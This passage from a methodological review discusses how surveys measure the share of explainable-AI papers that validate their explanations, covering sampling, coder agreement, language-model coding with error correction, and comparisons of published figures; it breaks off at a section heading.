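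An auditor can estimate recall by reading a random sample of the papers that the query did not return. In an invented example, a group of conferences published 10,000 papers and the query found 300 relevant ones. The auditor reads 200 of the other 9,700 and finds that 4 (2%) are relevant. At that rate, the query missed about 194 relevant papers, and its recall is 300/494, or 61%. The estimate is rough, because 4 out of 200 is compatible with about 80 to 490 missed papers.

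Low recall distorts the result only if the missed papers differ from the found ones. If 20% of the found papers in this example validate their claims and 50% of the missed ones do, the true share is about 32%.

The share depends on which papers are included. The 49 papers that Nauta and colleagues dropped in their last step apply or evaluate existing methods, so they are probably more likely than the remaining 312 to contain tests. If 150 of the 312 papers and all 49 of the dropped ones contained a test, the share would be 48% without the dropped papers and 55% with them. Leaving them out made sense because Nauta and colleagues wanted to know how authors evaluate a method when they first present it, but it means the result is not a share of all explainability papers.

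### Random and purposive samples

If there are too many papers to read, researchers can draw a random sample. Every paper in the frame then has a known chance of selection, which justifies generalising from the sample to the frame. In a purposive sample, researchers choose papers to meet a goal, such as covering every major method. Lin and Liu used purposive samples for both of their audits, of 10 and 30 papers, and Joshi and colleagues used one of 50 papers.

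Purposive samples can show that a practice occurs in several branches of a field, but not how common it is, because the papers that researchers think of picking may be more or less rigorous than average. Lin and Liu say that their findings are not estimates of prevalence.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result, but it allows only for chance in which papers were drawn and can't correct for a sample that wasn't random. Lin and Liu found no sections on identification assumptions in their 30 papers. If they had drawn those papers at random, that result would still have been compatible with a true share of up to about 11%, according to the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples. Because they chose the papers, that limit doesn't apply.

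Nauta and colleagues reviewed every paper in their frame, so their figures don't need an interval for sampling error. The uncertainty comes from papers that their query missed and papers that the reviewers misread.

### What the coders read

Coders can label many more papers if they read only the abstracts, but this can determine the result in advance. Lin and Liu's coders worked from the titles and abstracts of the 30 papers, plus basic details such as the venue. Abstracts almost never list a paper's sections, so the count of zero was close to guaranteed. Their smaller audit is better evidence on this point because its single coder also searched the main text of the ten papers. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts because readers are most likely to see that part of a paper. That is a fair reason to study what abstracts disclose, but not to draw conclusions from them about what the papers contain.

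Full-text surveys can also miss tests. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where machine learning authors often put additional experiments, so they probably recorded some tests as missing that were in the appendices.

Coders also need a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling each case. Some of these rules can affect the result as much as the choice of papers. Nauta and colleagues did not count it as an evaluation when authors used an explanation to learn about the model, such as whether it was biased. Someone with a broader definition of a behavioural test might count some of these cases. Joshi and colleagues told their coders to treat "may encode" like "encodes", because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader might take away.

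### Agreement beyond chance

If a second person applies the same codebook to the same papers, we can see how much the labels depend on who is reading. Raw agreement, the share of papers that both coders label alike, can be a misleading measure of this because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will agree on most papers even if they ignore the content.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

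κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. To get P_e, we imagine that each coder keeps their own share of "yes" answers but hands them out at random. Krippendorff's alpha instead compares disagreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement. D_e is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from all coders' labels pooled together. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels, and ordered categories.

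In the invented results below, two coders answer three questions about the same 100 papers.

| | Faithfulness test? | User study? | Limitations discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| Only coder A says yes | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Only coder B says yes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

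For user studies, each coder labels 10 papers "yes". Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. For alpha, the pool has 20 "yes" and 180 "no" labels, and two random labels from it differ about 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. The coders agree on 90% of papers, the same rate as for faithfulness tests, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 papers in which at least one of them saw a user study.

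Kappa and alpha differ on the third question, where coder A answers yes three times as often as coder B. Kappa calculates chance agreement using each coder's own rate of yes answers, while alpha counts the difference between those rates as disagreement, so alpha is lower.

Lin and Liu's results show the same pattern. Their two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its identification assumptions in 57% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26 and an alpha of only 0.14. The coders evidently used the labels at different rates, and Lin and Liu report that the coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as support for their proposal, since it suggests that papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough to recognise. But it might equally mean that the codebook should have defined "partial" better.

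A clearer codebook can greatly increase agreement between annotators. In a political science experiment reported in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students label the same texts without discussing them. For one concept, their alpha was about 0.27. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same students relabelled the texts, alpha rose to about 0.64.

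### Settling disagreements

When coders disagree about a case, they can discuss it until they reach consensus or ask a third person to decide. Either method produces a single figure that doesn't show how many cases were doubtful. Lin and Liu instead reported two counts of how many of the 30 papers used a validation metric as causal support without separately stating its assumptions. Both coders said yes for 19 papers (63%) and at least one said yes for 26 (87%), so they disagreed on seven.

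Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar range for texts that remain ambiguous after the codebook has been improved as far as possible. They count every ambiguous text as a "no" to get the lower bound and as a "yes" to get the upper bound. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a false consensus, though the range can be too wide to be useful. It also covers only the ambiguity that someone noticed, so it misses cases where coders agree because they misunderstand the codebook in the same way.

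### Claims from the same paper

A count of claims needs a wider interval than a count of the same number of papers. Authors who run causal tests for one claim are likely to run them for the next, so a fifth claim from the same paper adds less information than a claim from a new one. A common approximation is

effective number of claims = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of claims, m is the average number per paper, and ρ measures how alike the claims within a paper are. In Joshi and colleagues' sample, n is 186 and m is about 3.7. If the claims in a paper were no more alike than claims from different papers, ρ would be 0 and all 186 would count in full. If every paper either tested all of its claims or none, ρ would be 1 and the 186 claims would be worth only 50.

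Researchers don't need to know ρ to calculate an interval. They can resample whole papers, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 50 papers at random from the 50 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the claims from the drawn papers and calculate the share of interest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
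4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims they examined used stronger causal wording than the method supported. Resampling their data 10,000 times gave an interval of about 44% to 63%, compared with about 46% to 61% if the claims were treated as independent. Neither interval accounts for the researchers' choice of papers.

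### Language models as coders

A team can take months to read hundreds of papers, while Joshi and colleagues spent about $139 to have seven models classify papers' claims. They decided in advance to count an alpha above 0.6 as substantial agreement. The models' alpha was 0.66 on what kind of evidence a method provides but only 0.56 on how strongly a claim is worded, and all seven gave the same rating for strength of wording on 34% of the claims.

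The measured share can depend on the procedure as well as the model, so a survey needs to report both. The figure of 53.5% came from Claude Opus 4.5 in an interactive session, where it could search for papers and people oversaw the work. When the same model classified the same claims with a single fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%, more than ten percentage points lower.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them would not prove them right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. With models in place of claims, the formula for claims within a paper gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the nine models provided about as much information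 as two independent ones. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models accept the same false statement. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false statements and another accepts 5%. Both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, but 5% if the second model errs only where the first does. In one of the paper's comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models doesn't avoid the problem either, since *Correlated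 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that a literature survey could use without human labels. Researchers would ask a model whether a paper includes a user study and, in a separate run, whether it lacks one. If both answers are yes, at least one is wrong. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum error rate. The real rate can be far higher, because the two answers don't contradict each other when both are wrong.

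Recent models may be no worse than human coders, who also make mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three doctoral students on texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies with clearer concepts, the students' average agreement with each other, measured by alpha, was 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. The models also disagreed most about the texts the students disagreed about. This is good evidence that a current model can do the work of an untrained human coder given the same instructions. A trained team would probably agree more than these students did, and deciding whether a long technical paper contains a fair test may be harder than classifying a political text.

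### Correcting a model's count

If people check some of a model's labels, they can use its error rates to correct the total. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of papers with a practice that the model correctly labels "yes", and specificity is the share of papers without it that the model correctly labels "no". The model's "yes" labels are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

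Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language models that grade other models' answers. It works the same way for models that label papers.

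Take Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 617 papers, in which a model found claimed faithfulness tests in 56% of papers and claimed user studies in 11%, and agreed with the researchers on 22 of 25 spot checks (88%). They did not publish separate rates, so assume for illustration that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.88. The corrected share for faithfulness tests is

(0.56 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.76 ≈ 58%.

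The correction barely matters here. For user studies, however, it gives

(0.11 + 0.88 − 1) / 0.76 = −0.01 / 0.76 ≈ −1%,

which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.88, the model would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none had one. Its actual figure of 11% is lower than that, so its specificity for this question is probably better than 0.88. Spotting a user study may well be easier than answering the other questions.

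Overall agreement can't show which pair of rates is correct, because many pairs produce the same 88%. If the correct answer was "yes" in 40% of the checks, every pair in this table gives 88% agreement.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed 56% becomes | Observed 11% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.98 | 76% | 13% |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 58% | −1% |
| 0.97 | 0.82 | 48% | −9% |

Even the figure for faithfulness tests could change substantially. The 88% accuracy estimate is based on 22 correct answers out of 25, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 70% to 96%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.96, the 11% would become about 8%. The survey asked 20 questions about each paper, so 25 random checks tested each question about once on average and provide almost no evidence about accuracy on the user study question in particular.

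Errors of this kind usually inflate rare categories, because the model has many more papers to flag wrongly than to miss. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) gives an example from 2,977 police incident logs. Correction reduced the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, but the share with signs of homelessness, the rarer category, fell proportionally more, from 9.7% to 2.9%.

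A model that misses most cases makes the measured share too low, and correction may not fix this. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and it reported no defects in one set of conversations. An observed share of zero stays at zero after correction, however many cases the model has missed.

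*Catching One in Five* also warns against applying error rates measured on one unit to another. For example, researchers should not use sensitivity for single claims to correct a count of papers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing the papers to check by the same random procedure as the main sample. If researchers check only famous papers with clearly labelled sections, they will probably overestimate how well the model does on the rest.

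The interval for a corrected share must include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance. Write p for the observed share among n papers and θ for the corrected share. Let s₁ be the sensitivity, measured on m₁ papers that have the practice, and s₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ papers that lack it. Then

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)².

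When a practice is rare, θ is small and the specificity term matters far more than the sensitivity term. Suppose researchers checked the user-study question on 200 papers, 150 without a user study and 50 with one, and found a specificity of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.90. Correcting the observed 11% would give about 9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 13%.

Resampling can account for both this uncertainty and the grouping within papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of 82 papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity from their uncertainty distributions, and applied the correction. They had not checked the model on pairs of comments by human reviewers, so they had to assume that the same rates held for those pairs.

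Alternatively, researchers can use prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, they take the model's share for all papers and add the average difference between human and model labels (human minus model) on a random subset, without dividing by the model's error rates. For example, if the model labels 11% of all papers as having user studies, but in a random sample of 100 it labels 12 that way and people label 9, the corrected share is 11% + (9% − 12%) = 8%.

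Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a refined version of prediction-powered inference held up better than Rogan and Gladen's formula when the model was a poor judge. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for such a model, so small errors in those rates become large errors in the result. However, Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when validation is more common among the checked papers than in the full set, provided that the model's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation, but it is probably the safer choice for a literature survey, as long as the researchers can check a random sample of the papers they are surveying.

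Applying one set of error rates to every group can distort a comparison. Fiedler describes a test on biology questions in which using the same error rates for two models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate one was better. Similarly, if a model recognises user studies better in recent papers than in old ones, applying a single correction to all years could produce a false increase in the share of validated claims.

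### Auditing a published figure

An auditor can start by rerunning the original search, which requires the exact query, database and date. Nauta and colleagues report all three. The number of papers left after each step is also useful, because it shows where a new search diverges from the original. A list of the papers is even more useful. Nauta and colleagues put their 312 online, but Joshi and colleagues kept the names of most of their papers private to avoid singling out authors, which makes their labels harder for outsiders to check. They also mention 57 annotated papers in their description of the data files but report 50 in the study. The larger number may include the seven papers they excluded, but an auditor would have to ask them to confirm this.

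The next step is to relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. When a practice is rare, a simple random sample would waste most of the effort on papers that lack it. If a survey reports user studies in 68 of 617 papers, an auditor could read all 68 to find any that were wrongly counted, plus a random 200 of the other 549 to find any that were missed. Each missed paper in that sample would represent about 2.7 of the 549.

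Joshi and colleagues checked 43 of their 186 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them. Most of the mistakes were about where in the paper a claim appeared. In two more serious cases, the model had classed experiments that involved ablation as purely observational.

A 2022 audit of health research by Noah Haber and colleagues suggests that labels for causal wording should be checked with particular care. They took 65 articles from each of 18 prominent journals, and three reviewers rated how strongly each article implied that one thing caused another. The reviewers differed widely in how causal they found particular words, and more than half of them thought that even "association" implied some causation. If one auditor relabels claims alone, the results may therefore reflect that person's own sense of the language.

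Finally, the auditor can trace how later papers quote the figure, because papers often cite sources that don't support their claims. *MyCites* reports an analysis of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the statement at all and another 11.1% were open to other readings. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"* discusses a project that traced claims about the number of physician suicides and could not identify a single primary source.

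The model for this work is Steven Greenberg's 2009 study of a belief about the cause of a muscle disease. Greenberg mapped how papers cited one another in support of the belief, and found that citation alone had given it more authority than the evidence justified. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a later analysis that found the same patterns in research on a type of lung surgery. Authors neglected papers that weakened the belief, repeated it in papers with no data of their own, and presented hypotheses as facts by citing them. Only two of the 51 studies in that analysis cited an article that questioned whether the surgery worked.

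To build such a map, researchers give every paper an identifier and record each citation as a link, as *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* did for trials and reviews of diets for heart disease. For a statistic about validation, they would also record the wording at each link, because writers often copy the number correctly but change its meaning. "56% of papers claim to test faithfulness" could become "56% of explanations are faithful", and a figure such as 0.7% for tests on people could be repeated without its denominator. Joshi and colleagues asked readers not to cite their result as evidence that findings in mechanistic interpretability are untrustworthy.

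## How often papers evaluate their explanations at all

Most counts of evaluation in explainable AI measure how many papers check their explanations in any way beyond showing a few examples. The results range from 5% to about two thirds of papers. Some of the figures that differ most cover overlapping years, so progress in the field can't explain the whole difference.

### Two early figures

The 5% comes from Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a broad survey of XAI. Nauta and colleagues report that 5% of the papers in that survey evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) describes the same 5% as papers with an "empirical" evaluation, meaning research on how explanations affect users. A paper that scored its explanations automatically, without participants, would count under the first description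 but not the second, so it is unclear which later figures are comparable to the 5%.

Nauta and colleagues also cite Nunes and Jannach's review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that each presented an explanation technique or tool. Only 21% of the studies contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

The other early figure that later reviews repeat comes from *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 and found no evaluation in 32%, a user study in 59% and an automatic evaluation in 9%. Almost all the papers concern robots or software agents that explain their own behaviour to people, such as a robot that signals its intentions with coloured lights. The review deliberately leaves out research on interpreting machine learning models. It includes agents that learn, but only three of its papers used neural networks to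 produce explanations. The 32% is therefore poor evidence about machine learning papers, although authors often cite it in that context.

*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* also changes how the results are described, calling the user studies "informal" and the remaining 9% "thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics". Anjomshoae and colleagues say neither. They note that the user studies involved fairly simple scenarios, and they suggest that researchers who used automatic measures may have lacked the time or the participants for a user study. The overview therefore presents a possible fallback as the most rigorous category.

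### Conference papers from 2014 to 2020

Nauta and colleagues provide a much firmer baseline for machine learning. Their percentages refer to the 312 papers from their twelve conferences that introduced an explanation method. Of these papers,

- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence,
- 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and
- 22% included a user study.

The figures add up to more than 100% because some papers had both a quantitative evaluation and a user study. Since 33% of papers had only anecdotes, at most 67% had either kind of evaluation, so at least 13% had both. Of the papers with a user study, 23% involved domain experts in a realistic application, which is about 5% of the 312 papers, or roughly 16.

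Some authors justified leaving out a quantitative evaluation by arguing that their model was interpretable by design, or by offering mathematical theory in place of measurements. Nauta and colleagues answer the first argument by citing Zachary Lipton, who pointed out that even a transparent kind of model can grow too large for anyone to follow. They also cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who suggested holding models that are interpretable by design to the same standard as any other explanation.

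Nauta and colleagues found that from 2016 to 2020 the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. They left out 2014 and 2015, which contributed only eight papers in total. Papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one also became more common in 2019 and 2020. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation in the field is maturing, which seems right for automatic measures, though the change was modest.

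### What the 58% includes

A quantitative evaluation can measure many things besides faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation. They call faithfulness "correctness" and use "coherence" for agreement with what people already believe, which is close to plausibility. "Output-completeness" is how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs, and "compactness" is the explanation's size.

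Authors measured coherence and output-completeness most often, and correctness less often. In most papers with a quantitative evaluation, they measured only one or two of the twelve properties. In 73 papers, about 40% of those with such an evaluation, they measured only one, often coherence.

Measuring coherence can be misleading. Suppose a method produces a heat map to explain why an image classifier answered "bird", and researchers score the map by how much it overlaps with an outline that a person drew around the bird. If the classifier actually recognises birds by the sky behind them, a faithful map will highlight the sky and score low, while a method that highlights whatever object is in the middle of the picture will score high. This is a test, since the result could have been bad, but it tests whether the map matches human expectations.

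Compactness has even less to do with faithfulness. A list of three rules is easier to read than a list of thirty, but its length doesn't show whether the model follows the rules.

Nauta and colleagues also list the automatic tests used in all 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method, and cite the papers that used each one. About 60 papers compared explanations with an expected answer from domain knowledge, as in the bird example. About 30 used incremental deletion, the causal test that removes the highest-ranked parts of the input first. The effect on the model's output should differ clearly from that of removing parts in random order.

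Eighteen papers used synthetic data, which can provide a known right answer. The researcher builds a dataset that can be solved by only one line of reasoning, confirms that the model solves it almost perfectly, and checks whether the explanation recovers that reasoning. Only five papers are listed as using a randomised-network control.

The catalogue cites roughly 65 of the 361 papers (18%) under tests of correctness. The share rises to about 26% with the addition of tests of whether an explanation reproduces or preserves the model's output, which many researchers would also call faithfulness tests. Both figures are well below 58%, and they are better estimates of how often authors in those years tested whether an explanation was true of the model.

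### Conference papers from 2023 onwards

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 more recent papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to judge whether each paper was mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about it. They give the period as 2023–2024, but their breakdown covers NeurIPS and ICML for 2023 and 2024, and ICLR for 2024 and 2025.

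The published percentages are plain averages across these six editions, so a small edition counts as much as a large one. Judging by the decimals, the smallest had about 38 relevant papers and the largest about 163. Weighting the editions by size would hardly change the results for faithfulness tests or user studies.

To check whether the results were specific to these conferences, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and 108 from ACL 2025, a language processing conference.

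| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| A simulated user study | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| A concrete practical benefit | 76% | 85% | 86% |

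The model was asked whether each paper claims to conduct experiments to validate faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that they did not ask it to judge whether the experiments were sound. If the bird paper had described its overlap score as a faithfulness test, the right answer would have been yes. A paper with a careful ablation might get a no if it never connected the ablation with faithfulness. The 56% therefore measures how authors describe their work, and the model's coding errors also affect it.

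An explanation method can pass one genuine faithfulness test and fail another, because the tests measure different things. For heat maps, Moshkovitz and colleagues mention tests that randomise the model's weights, perturb the input or retrain the model. An author who runs several tests and reports only the one that went well would still be among the 56%.

The share of papers claiming a faithfulness test ranged from 49% at NeurIPS 2023 to 63% at ICLR 2024. Between the two editions of each conference, it rose by about two points at NeurIPS and fell by about five at ICML and about two at ICLR. Two editions of each conference are too few to show a trend.

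The low share of formal definitions also matters for testing, because authors who haven't said what their explanation is supposed to achieve can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a definition needn't be mathematical, so the 11% figure probably understates how many papers had a testable goal. But they also found that about 20% of papers were mainly theoretical, and that the theory usually concerned side issues instead of explainability itself.

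The claims of practical benefit are harder to interpret. The question covered benefits demonstrated in experiments, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or finding spurious correlations. Some of these experiments may have been good behavioural tests. If an explanation points to a flaw, and fixing that flaw improves the model on new data, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. Nauta and colleagues did not count such uses as evaluation, so the same paper could be classed as untested in their survey and as showing a concrete benefit in the later one.

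The high figure also seems to conflict with Moshkovitz and colleagues' main argument that explanations rarely influence real work. Both could be true if authors can usually find one task on which their method helps, but other people seldom adopt the method.

### What users of these methods check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods, asking about a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, nine had worked only with models simple enough to read directly. That left 34, of whom 24 were academics and six worked in industry.

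Respondents could choose several answers when asked how they had evaluated whether their explanations were correct:

- 15 compared them with expert knowledge.
- 13 ran sanity checks suited to the problem.
- 12 used a quantitative metric.
- 4 ran a user study.
- 8 had not evaluated correctness, or assumed it.

The most common check was again to compare explanations with what people already believed. Eighteen respondents picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten mentioned rigorous research behind it.

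Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. At least seven must therefore have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them. They may have been right, because an explanation can suggest a good idea that the user then confirms another way. But Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. They also warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey.

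### Papers that apply explanation methods

Researchers in medicine, finance and other fields often use ready-made explanation methods. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) investigated whether authors call a model "explainable" merely because they ran such a method on it. They searched the Scopus database for papers from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned SHAP or LIME. (LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs.) They kept 187 open-access papers that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable or interpretable, in the title or elsewhere.

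In 152 of these papers (81%), the authors did not evaluate the explanations at all. Any quantitative or qualitative experiment on the quality of the explanations counted as evaluation, even a case study. Mainali, the first author, reviewed all the full texts, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed.

Of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method, 16 (33%) evaluated it, compared with only 19 (14%) of the 138 that used existing methods. Researchers in the second group may have thought that a popular tool needed no further testing. This is not unreasonable in general, since scientists don't usually revalidate a standard instrument for every study. But Mainali and Weber argue that the quality of these explanations varies with the application. They cite one study in which feature attribution picked out misleading features, and another in which an evaluation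 with human experts showed that explanations from SHAP, LIME and a third method were unhelpful.

The papers that did evaluate their explanations show that good tests were available. Böhle and colleagues, for example, arranged images of different classes in a three-by-three grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the correct image. A method that highlights eye-catching regions regardless of class would score badly.

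Validation is more common in cancer imaging. For *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed and Scopus for papers published from 2017 to 2024 that used explainable AI on scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms. Three reviewers divided up the full texts, and a fourth checked a random ten from each batch. Of the 371 studies included, 193 (52%) reported some validation of the explanations and 178 (48%) reported none.

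Among the 193 studies with some validation, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 combined several approaches, ten relied on quantitative metrics, and eight on comparison with clinical knowledge. The categories overlap slightly. Expert judgement is valuable in medicine, but it can easily become another test of plausibility. A radiologist may confirm that a heat map covers the tumour even though the model relied on something else in the scan.

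Only 65 of the 371 studies shared their code, so outsiders could rarely run the missing tests themselves. The field may also be doing somewhat worse than the 52% suggests, because Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded papers that mentioned explainability without giving any detail about the method, and researchers who treat explanation as an afterthought probably test it less.

Some reviews contain numbers that give poor estimates of how often papers evaluate their explanations. *XAI Evaluation Metrics Taxonomies Concepts and Applications* (2023) found 6,122 articles on XAI, of which about 884 (14%) included metrics for explanations. That number came from a first screening, which can easily miss tests that appear only in the body of a paper. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, screened 4,044 papers and kept 42 (1%) in which medical professionals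 had evaluated explanations. This 1% isn't the share of medical XAI papers with such an evaluation, because the 4,044 were everything that a broad database search returned.

### Comparing the counts

| Count | Papers | What counts as evaluation | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | XAI papers, up to 2018 | Evaluating the method and quantifying its relevance | 5% |
| Nunes and Jannach | 190 studies of explanation tools, 1990–2017 | Anything beyond toy examples | 21% |
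| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 papers on agents and robots, 2008–2018 | Any evaluation | 68% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers with new methods, 2014–2020 | Anything beyond anecdotes | 67% |
| Nauta and colleagues | The same 312 papers | Quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers, 2023–2025 editions | A claimed faithfulness test | 56% |
| *XAI Evaluation Metrics Taxonomies Concepts and Applications* | 6,122 XAI articles, up to 2023 | Metrics noticed in a first screening | 14% |
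| Mainali and Weber | 187 applied papers using SHAP or LIME, 2016–2022 | Any experiment on the explanations | 19% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer-imaging studies, 2017–2024 | Any validation of the explanations | 52% |

Changing what counts as an evaluation can by itself produce differences as large as any in this table. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 67% evaluate their explanations with more than anecdotes, 58% include a quantitative evaluation, 22% include a user study, and 5% include a user study with experts in a realistic application. In cancer imaging, the share of studies with an evaluation drops from 52% to about 3% if we count only those that relied on quantitative metrics.

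The choice of papers also matters. Mainali and Weber found an evaluation in a third of the papers that proposed new methods, while Nauta and colleagues found a quantitative evaluation in 58% of the papers they reviewed. Definitions can't explain this gap, because Mainali and Weber used the looser one, which should have raised their figure. Nauta and colleagues drew their papers from twelve highly selective conferences, where reviewers may expect some measurement, whereas Mainali and Weber's Scopus papers came from across the literature. Mainali and Weber might also have judged papers more strictly, which could account for part of the gap.

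The two counts of applied papers, 19% and 52%, are harder to reconcile. The cancer-imaging studies are more recent, with over half from 2024, and their authors can probably consult a radiologist more easily than most authors can consult an expert in their field. The review also left out the papers with the most superficial explanations. Any of these could have contributed to the difference.

Real improvement can explain only a small part of the jump from 5% to 58%. Adadi and Berrada's survey appeared in 2018, in the middle of the period that Nauta and colleagues cover, and the yearly share rose only slightly within that period. Nauta and colleagues compare their 58% with the earlier 5% and 21% and infer that evaluation has become more extensive, though they acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have influenced the result.

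The share of papers with user studies, by contrast, fell from 22% in the older conference survey to 11% in the newer one. This probably reflects the choice of conferences more than a decline. The older survey included CVPR and ACL, where user studies appeared in 19% and 20% of papers by the newer survey's method, though that is only about 15 and 21 papers.

The strongest evidence of real progress is in tests of faithfulness. About 18% to 26% of papers from 2014 to 2020 used an automatic test of it, compared with the 56% of recent papers that claim one. Some of this increase is probably real, because researchers published prominent warnings about unfaithful explanations in the meantime. Some of it must come from a change in method, since people identified particular tests in the older papers, while a language model recorded what authors claimed in the recent ones. Applying the newer survey's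 questions to the 312 older papers, which are listed online with their labels, would help separate the real increase from the effect of the change in method.

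## How often explanations are tested on people

In 2017 Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg looked through 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI, in what they called a "light scan of the literature". According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), four of the papers cited relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included any empirical testing. Even if the 23 papers had been a random sample, finding none would have been compatible with a true share of up to about 14% of papers including such testing.

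Suh and colleagues asked the same question about the whole literature and arrived at 0.7%, far below the 22% and 11% in the two conference surveys. Suh had expected 30% or 40%, according to an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

### From 18,254 papers to 128

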